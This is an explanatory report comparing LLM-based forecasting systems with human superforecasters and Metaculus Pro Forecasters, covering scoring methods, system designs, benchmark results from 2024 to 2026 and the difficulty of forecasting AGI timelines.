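# Can large language models forecast AI progress and AGI timelines as well as human forecasters?

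## Forecasts, scores and the people models are compared with

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can answer questions in words and estimate probabilities, such as the percentage chance that a company will go public before March. On questions about politics, business or technology that are settled within a few months, the best systems built on LLMs now come close to the best human forecasters. It is less clear whether they can forecast the progress of AI itself, especially the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do.

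Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe AGI timing as an active concern for officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research, but they judge the forecasting methods immature. Language models largely drafted their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction for the research organisation RAND. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had, so a forecast that is wrong by ten years could well lead to the wrong policy.

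The other reason to ask is that human forecasts cost money and take time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts to forecast developments in their field. *Pro Forecasters*, a recruiting page for the public forecasting programme INFER, offered $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing test of forecasting skill, gave 39 strong human forecasters nine days to cover 200 questions between them. Teams entering a model get 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions. If the models' answers were good enough, a government office could get a new AGI timeline every day.

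### Forecasts and their resolution

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, as a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. A typical question from early 2026 on Metaculus, a platform where people and programs submit such forecasts, was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, somebody checks the facts and settles the question as Yes (1) or No (0), which forecasters call resolution. Resolution separates forecasts from opinion polls, which often have no right answer, and as Metaculus' *FAQ* points out, it lets participants build a track record.

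A forecast can depend more on a question's resolution rules than on the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. Mayland read the rules of the institute that awards the prize and found that two years must pass after a solution's publication, so the question would resolve No even if a correct proof were published in 2026. He put the chance at 2%.

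Mayland's other habit was to start from past data. Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust. For quantities, the starting point is a past value and its trend. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expected that share to double each year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and about 17% in 2030. The median forecast for 2027 among AI experts on the same panel was 7.3%.

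Base rates apply to whole sets of questions too. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. A forecaster who gave every question a 20% chance of resolving Yes would have been perfectly calibrated, because events given a 20% probability happened 20% of the time. But the forecasts would have been nearly useless, since they would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. A score therefore has to measure more than calibration.

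### Brier scores and head-to-head scores

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question it is the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, and for a set of *N* questions it is the average:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always completely confident in the wrong answer scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. As an example, two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, forecast three questions, of which only the first resolves Yes.

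| Question | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| 2 | No (0) | 20% | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 | 5% | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 3 | No (0) | 30% | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | 80% | (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.22 ÷ 3 = 0.073 | | 0.645 ÷ 3 = 0.215 |

Ben came closer on two of the three questions but still scored much worse, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident mistake. Early language models had the same problem. Lu (2025) notes in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that GPT-3-generation models tended to score worse than random guessing because they leaned toward very high and very low probabilities.

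Forecasters score best on average when they report the probability they believe. If Anna believes an event has a 70% chance and forecasts 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to certainty, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. For any belief *p*, the expected score, *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², is lowest when the forecast *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and researchers who pay for accuracy can use one to reward honest answers.

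A Brier score means little on its own, though. A forecaster who gave 20% to every yes-or-no question in the Metaculus tournament, without reading any of them, would have scored 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Lu warns that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, since some sets are harder. ForecastBench's public leaderboard now adjusts for difficulty and, as Epoch AI explains, converts the result into a "Brier Index". Unlike with Brier scores, higher is better, with 100% being perfect and 50% an uninformed guess.

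A simpler remedy is a head-to-head score, which compares two forecasters only on questions that both of them answered. For each question, the score measures the difference in accuracy between the two forecasts in effect at the same moment, and it then averages those differences. Anna comes out ahead of Ben because she is slightly less accurate on two questions but much more accurate on a third. Metaculus uses its own scale for this, on which 0 means equal accuracy and a negative number means that the first party did worse. Its tournaments use the name "bots" for forecasting systems that combine models with search and rules for merging answers. In spring 2026, a team of bots scored −1.25 against a team of professionals over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus therefore could not tell the two teams apart statistically, but it cautioned that 99 questions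 are too few to establish that they are equally accurate.

### Who the humans are

At least five kinds of people turn up in these comparisons, and they differ a great deal in skill and effort.

Researchers recruit members of the general public through survey panels and advertisements. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through the survey company Prolific and Facebook, and each spent about an hour on 20 questions. The crowd on a forecasting platform differs from the general public because its members chose to forecast and many do it regularly. When researchers say that a model matched "the crowd", they usually mean the combined forecast of these platform users.

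The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who placed in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that tournament or who have a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters kept their lead over other participants for several years, so luck is a poor explanation for their accuracy. But the tournament's questions were mostly geopolitical, and superforecasters don't necessarily have expertise in machine learning.

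Pro Forecasters are Metaculus's equivalent. According to Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters*, the platform has more than 11,000 resolved questions on which to judge candidates, and it also looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly. It hires the Pros out to clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the tournaments against bots, ten Pros work on the same questions, see each other's forecasts and can discuss them.

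The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes 339 domain experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and did not require them to have a forecasting record. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

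In nearly all of these studies, the human score is for a group's combined forecast rather than one person's. For yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast is normally the median, the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order. Combining forecasts makes the human side much harder to beat. If Anna and Ben average their forecasts, they get 82.5%, 12.5% and 55%, and a Brier score of 0.116, while their separate scores average 0.144. With squared errors, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, and it scores better whenever they disagree, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The median doesn't guarantee this, but one extreme answer hardly moves it, and Murphy and colleagues report that it performs well across many settings.

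The effect grows with more people. An aggregate forecast typically beats a large majority of the forecasters who contribute to it. The Metaculus community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's own leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, ahead of nearly all the people whose forecasts go into it. But the members' errors have to be at least partly independent. If everyone in a group has read the same exaggerated article, or works in the same industry where optimism is common, the median will be wrong in the same direction as their individual forecasts.

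Aggregation does not erase the differences between groups either. On the 200 ForecastBench questions the superforecasters' median scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121.

A claim that a model forecasts "as well as humans" could mean that it matches a typical member of the public, the median forecast of a crowd, one very good forecaster, or a team of very good forecasters who have talked to each other. Even "superforecaster-level" is ambiguous, because *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for either a top individual or the combined judgment of several. The choice of comparison group can change the result. In a Metaculus competition in spring 2026, one bot finished 33rd among 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and among them the bot was also 33rd, in the lower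 half.

### Three different tasks

How well models compare with human forecasters depends as much on the subject of the questions as on which forecasters they are compared with. Most of the evidence on models comes from short-term questions on general topics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Researchers can score these forecasts properly because the questions resolve quickly and in large numbers.

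Short-term questions about AI also resolve, but there are fewer of them. Some are about law and finance, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by March, and others are about technical progress, such as whether a new model will pass a certain score on a mathematics test. Forecasters who are good at the first kind may not be good at the second.

Predicting when AGI will arrive is a third task, and nobody, including the experts, has a track record on it because no cases have resolved. Sarma and colleagues argue that good calibration over months does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event decades away. They point to a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion. Given this disagreement, it is not obvious which group a model should match.

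People also disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that match or surpass people at most economically valuable work in many fields. Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An early definition of HLMI was a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made the definition more demanding, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) keeps the stricter wording, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from the 2024 paper's 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from a survey one year before.

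Unlike human forecasters, a model has a training cutoff, and its training text contains little or nothing from after that date. Lu lists a cutoff of September 30, 2023 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and of May 31, 2024 for a version of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so each model was about ten months out of date when it was new. Without a web search, such a model has to forecast from that older information. Testers also use the cutoff to separate prediction from memory, since a model may have learned the answer to any question that resolved before it. This separation is imprecise because, as Karger and colleagues note, published cutoffs are usually estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts.

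## How a language model produces a forecast

In June 2025, traders on a prediction market were betting on whether Elon Musk's company xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of the year. A language model without web search or other added software can answer such a question only from its training text. It writes some reasoning and then a line such as "Probability: 70%". It generates the number the same way as the rest of the text, partly at random, so the same model may write 60% on the next try.

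The simplest forecasting systems add little more than a search and a prompt to a language model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the prompt, about 30 lines long, that the platform's own baseline bots use. With this prompt, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes before giving a probability.

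### Cassi's system, stage by stage

A system from the company Cassi AI led ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described the system's method in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A system of this design might handle the Grok 4 question as follows (the details about Grok are invented).

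1. It generates sub-questions and search queries, such as whether xAI has announced a date and how late earlier versions of Grok were.
2. It sends the queries to a search service called Tavily and retrieves current pages.
3. It filters the pages for relevance and recency, which removes an old review of Grok 2.
4. Several models each make a forecast. In the run that Bastani and colleagues described, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
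5. Another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast.
6. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its forecast with the market price. When the two disagree significantly, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

The last stage improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but it relies on the forecasts of the people who set the market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how market prices affected a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a model without search scored 0.116, or 0.103 when given the price. Copying the price would have scored 0.096. With search, their system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, so it was not just copying. Still, the blogger Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found no ForecastBench entrant that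 had clearly beaten the market price by August 2026, after correcting for the number of entrants tested. This stage can't be used for questions about AI that have no market.

It is also unclear how many of the stages a strong model needs. In January, Cassi's entry tied for second place with one from xAI. The company gave a preview of Grok 4.20 the question, web search, search of the social network X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts.

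### What search adds

On June 27, 2025, Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the market's probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model whose training text ended in 2024 could not have included this announcement in its forecast without a search.

Alur and colleagues switched parts of their system on and off and scored each version on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

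| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three search queries, no follow-up | 0.1174 |
| Model chooses its own follow-up searches, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| The same, mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| The same, median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| A supervising model runs further searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with a final adjustment of the probability | 0.1076 |

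Search accounts for the largest improvement, 0.009. Follow-up searches matter because one article often reveals what to look for next. The version with three fixed queries resembles an influential system that Danny Halawi and colleagues built in 2024.

A backtest like this one can overstate how much search helps, since a search engine may return pages written after the event. So Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live markets in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search is much worse than the system would have got by answering 50% every time. Search probably made a much larger difference than in the backtest because the underlying model, o3, was by then more than a year out of date, whereas the backtest questions were written only weeks after its training cutoff.

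Metaculus's results are less clear. In its spring 2026 tournament, eleven bots used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research setups, and their scores were close. The bot that did no research did not score clearly differently from the one that used the news service AskNews. But these bots generally ran a single search, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer investigations. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a longer one, in which a commercial system from FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. It gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040.

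With that much material, a model can lose track of what it has found. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) had a model keep a running summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On 400 ForecastBench questions, this raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4.

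### Merging several forecasts

Two runs of the same system can search for different things and reach very different answers. Murphy asked one system five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four runs missed that the site used static map images, which somebody would have to redraw. The fifth took this into account and gave a probability of 28%. The mean of the five was 57%, and the answer turned out to be No. The mean was worse than the best run, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would be best.

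Suppose five runs on the Grok 4 question give 40%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. Their mean is 70% and their median is 75%. The 40% forecast pulls the mean down, but the median would still be 75% if that forecast were 4%. The median is safer if the low forecast is a mistake, and the mean is better if it reflects evidence that the other runs missed. In Alur and colleagues' test, the mean and median performed almost equally well, and both were clearly better than a single run. Most of the gain came from the first five forecasts.

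Having a model merge the forecasts, as Cassi does, is riskier. When Alur and colleagues gave a model ten forecasts and asked for a better one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervising model, which could run new searches, did better, but the system kept the mean unless the supervisor had high confidence in its change. When Murphy tried a version of this method, it did worse than the mean.

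In *LEAP* (a method unrelated to the expert panel of that name), Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model assess each piece of evidence separately. A fixed formula, Bayes' rule, then combines these assessments with a base rate into a forecast. Given the same evidence, this improved most of their accuracy measures. Murphy tested a similar method on 80 questions and found it less accurate, with a Brier Index of 65.7 at best, compared with 70.4 when the model updated its own probability.

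Adding more forecasters helps only if they are good. Metaculus merged the bots from its spring tournament into teams of different sizes and compared each team with its Pro Forecasters. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. The choice of model matters at least as much. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 in Alur and colleagues' system, without the supervisor, improved the score on a harder set of market questions from 0.1485 to 0.1242. Metaculus also ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

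### Letting the models deliberate

Human teams often forecast better after they discuss their reasons. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether models do too, using 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models forecast each question separately. Each model then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and gave a new probability, and the researchers took the median of the new probabilities. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others were three copies of one model. In some groups all members had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it.

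The researchers scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, so a lower score is better.

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
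| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4%, and copies of the same model did not improve. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same errors and so gain little from each other. But only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for running four tests (0.017 × 4 = 0.068). The extra information did not improve the forecasts, perhaps because it consisted of short summaries of users' comments, which gave the models little useful knowledge to combine.

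### Extremizing and Platt scaling

Alur and colleagues found that models were too cautious. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a merged probability *p* away from 50%:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *d* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, and *d* is a number greater than 1. Alur and colleagues used √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. For the Grok 4 forecast of 70%, the logarithm of the odds is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. The same calculation changes 30% to 19% and leaves 50% unchanged.

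Platt scaling uses the same formula, usually with an added constant, and normally estimates its numbers from forecasts on resolved questions. If those forecasts were overconfident, *d* comes out below 1 and the adjustment pulls probabilities toward 50%.

Extremizing improves accuracy only if the forecasts are too cautious. If events given 70% happen 80% of the time, raising the forecast to 81% improves the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. If they happen 70% of the time, the same change worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.22.

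Older models seem to have needed the correction. It gave Alur and colleagues their second-largest improvement, and Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025. Newer models may not need it. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi omits the step because it finds current models broadly well calibrated. A developer would therefore have to check a particular model's calibration before deciding whether to apply the correction.

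### Training on past questions

Developers can also train a model on questions whose outcomes they know, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The forecasting company Mantic did this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger general model. Lightning Rod Labs trained a small model, Foresight-32B, in a similar way. On a different scale, where lower is better, it scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a general model several times its size.

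Both results come from backtests. In Murphy's comparison, Foresight-32B did not beat a simple baseline that copied market prices and used base rates. Training looks like a good way to make a cheap model competitive, but there is less evidence that it improves on the best models.

### What winning bot makers did differently

Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its fall 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for the others, and typically called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7. About a third of winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the others did. Among the winners, those who calculated base rates or kept their probabilities within limits, such as 2% and 98%, tended to score higher.

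Most of these findings did not replicate when Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026. Its *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* compared 33 features with the scores of up to 42 bots and found no statistically significant correlations after correcting for the number of tests. The correlation between capping and scores fell from 0.48 to −0.03, and the one for base rates fell from 0.38 to 0.02. Looking up similar questions or markets again correlated with better scores (0.34), as did using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (0.42). Extremizing correlated with worse scores (−0.30). Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so even these patterns may be misleading.

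Bot makers' comments suggest that avoiding serious mistakes matters more than any clever technique. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one maker reports finishing 20th in the fall with a simple bot. For spring, the same maker added extremizing, crowd forecasts and a rule that stopped the bot from answering when it found too little research, and the bot fell to about 63rd.

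### How far bare models trail full systems

In the most widely cited estimate, Metaculus wrote in May 2026 that good added software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best systems beat a baseline bot by 5 to 11 points per question on a scale that measures accuracy relative to other entrants. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals about six to twelve months of progress.

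That estimate is now old, and Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that several people in the field thought it too low. Tournament rankings partly support them. Metaculus's best baseline bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But the last two results are both just outside the top 10%, so the bot's relative standing did not decline further after fall 2025. The spring bot also ran on GPT-5.1, while most of the leading bot makers who answered the survey used the newer GPT-5.4, so some of the gap came from its older model.

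Even Metaculus's baseline searches for news once and combines five forecasts, so a model with no help should trail by more than nine months. How much more depends on how much has changed since the model's training cutoff. Alur and colleagues' full system beat its version without search by 0.015 on the questions from July 2024. On the live markets of August 2025, turning search off worsened the score by 0.26.

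## Models against top human forecasters on general questions

Two projects regularly compare forecasting systems with top human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, and Metaculus's FutureEval compares them with Metaculus Pro Forecasters. In 2025 the humans were clearly ahead in both. By the summer of 2026, neither project could find a statistically significant difference between the humans and the best systems.

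### ForecastBench

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The two kinds count equally toward the overall score.

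Entrants to the main "tournament" leaderboard can use any tools. They also receive each market question's market price from ten days before the deadline. A separate leaderboard covers models that get no tools or market prices.

The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round on July 21, 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. They also saw the market prices. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, according to Dominus's count.

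In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with the raw score of 0.096 from the original study. GPT-4, released about two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131, so models had closed 0.03 of a 0.05 gap in that time. Over the previous year, the general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd.

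In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. It reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's multi-stage system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before calling a difference statistically significant.

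Models had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May. Looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates helps on these questions, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions only. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, since many concern one-off events. In the summer of 2026, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. Even so, the institute wrote that its results fit parity better than a lead for the models.

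It also announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### Metaculus's Pros against bots

Anyone can enter a bot in FutureEval, where developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). Metaculus also gives ten Pros a random sample of the tournament's questions. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

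Metaculus then compares two teams. It ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not get, picks the best ten, and merges their forecasts and the Pros' in the same way. If a question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots forecast 70%, the Pros forecast 80%, and the question resolves Yes, the bots get 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it resolves No, the score uses the probabilities of No, so the bots get 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 40.5.

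The Pros have come out ahead in all six comparisons.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

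*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figures except for the confidence interval, which is an approximation calculated from the score and the p-value. The teams had 93 scored questions in common in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026.

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. A different mix of question types can't explain the improvement, because the bots did much better on every type. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported scores of −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice questions. In spring 2026 the scores were −2.5, 3.5 and −5.0, although there were only nine multiple-choice questions. The apparent decline in early 2025 is harder to interpret, because the 2024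 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions and the bots did poorly on the new types.

In spring, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred. The bots still nearly matched the Pros' average score because they won their questions by larger margins.

Individual rankings also favor the Pros. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the top ten places, ahead of every bot. In spring 2026, they took nine of the top ten. That summer they took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

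Individual Pros might look stronger in these rankings than the team scores suggest, for two reasons. First, the rankings use total points, which penalizes bots that miss questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question in spring, about the same as the fourth-best Pro, but placed 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Second, the Pros can read each other's forecasts and comments before finalizing their own, so each already benefits from the group's knowledge. A bot working alone gets this benefit only when Metaculus merges its forecasts with those of other bots.

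### Why a statistical tie is not proof of equality

A large p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that the test was too noisy to tell them apart. In Metaculus's results for the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9 against the Pros with a p-value of 0.079, so the two groups were statistically indistinguishable by the usual standard. Concluding that the bots had reached parity would have been a mistake, as the results two quarters later showed.

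To support a claim of equality, researchers would need to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If a gap of less than 5 points counts as equal, the spring result supports equality, because its interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, lies just inside that range. Five points is roughly a 5% relative difference in the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The spring result would not support equality under a stricter limit of 2 points. The summer result is weaker evidence of equality, even though its average is closer to zero, because its interval is nearly twice as wide.

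A stricter test would need many more questions. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

ForecastBench has the same problem. On market questions, Dominus estimates that Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points (interval 0.006 to 0.040) and that the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035). Combined, these intervals roughly imply that Cassi could be anywhere from 0.03 better than the superforecasters to 0.02 worse. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.02, so the market questions that had resolved by August could not rule out a gap of that size in either direction.

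The bots' improvement relative to the Pros is well established, because the spring 2026 interval does not overlap with the one from the second quarter of 2025. It is uncertain whether the Pros still have a small lead.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which humans and bots compete on the same leaderboard. Metaculus's own simple bots have done fairly well in it. Metaculus reports that one of them came 37th among 551 humans in summer 2025 and 23rd among 539 that fall. Among people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it ranked 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42.

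Specialized systems have done better. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and a system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

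De Neufville also compares the Cups to exhibition matches, which seems right because, with only fifty questions, a few lucky forecasts can decide who wins, and the leaders can change before the last questions resolve. Astral Codex Ten concluded from the spring result that humans and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat", but a tournament with this much luck can't show whether they are equal or one side is better. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus.

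In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The summer FutureEval results, published two weeks later, are slightly less favorable to AI. The bots as a team were close to equal with the Pros, but four individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, responded to the July announcement within days. Its post *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score from July 2024, and that the test left out much of what makes superforecasters good. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although randomized experiments in the original superforecasting research found that teams consistently beat individuals. An earlier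 post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that each question got about eight forecasters on average, compared with at least 16 in the company's basic paid service. AI developers also now know exactly what kinds of dataset questions to expect, which the superforecasters did not know in 2024.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair points. The institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Human forecasters may well have improved since 2024, partly because they now use AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%.

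The best evidence against this objection is from FutureEval, which has none of these defects. Its Pros make new forecasts each season, discuss the questions with each other and can use any tools they want. Some have told Metaculus that learning to work as a team helped them more than AI tools did. If models matched humans on ForecastBench mainly because the human baseline was outdated and poorly organized, the Pros should still be winning easily on FutureEval, as they did in 2025. In July, Good Judgment pointed out that the Pros had led every quarterly comparison by a large margin. That was true of the results available at the time, but in the spring 2026 results, which Metaculus published in September, the margin shrank to about one point.

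### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so ForecastBench has to correct for the possibility that one of them had easier questions.

For market questions, a forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so the market's error serves as the measure of difficulty. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means they beat the market. Dataset questions have no market, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This works a little like a chess rating, which can use shared opponents to compare two players who have never met.

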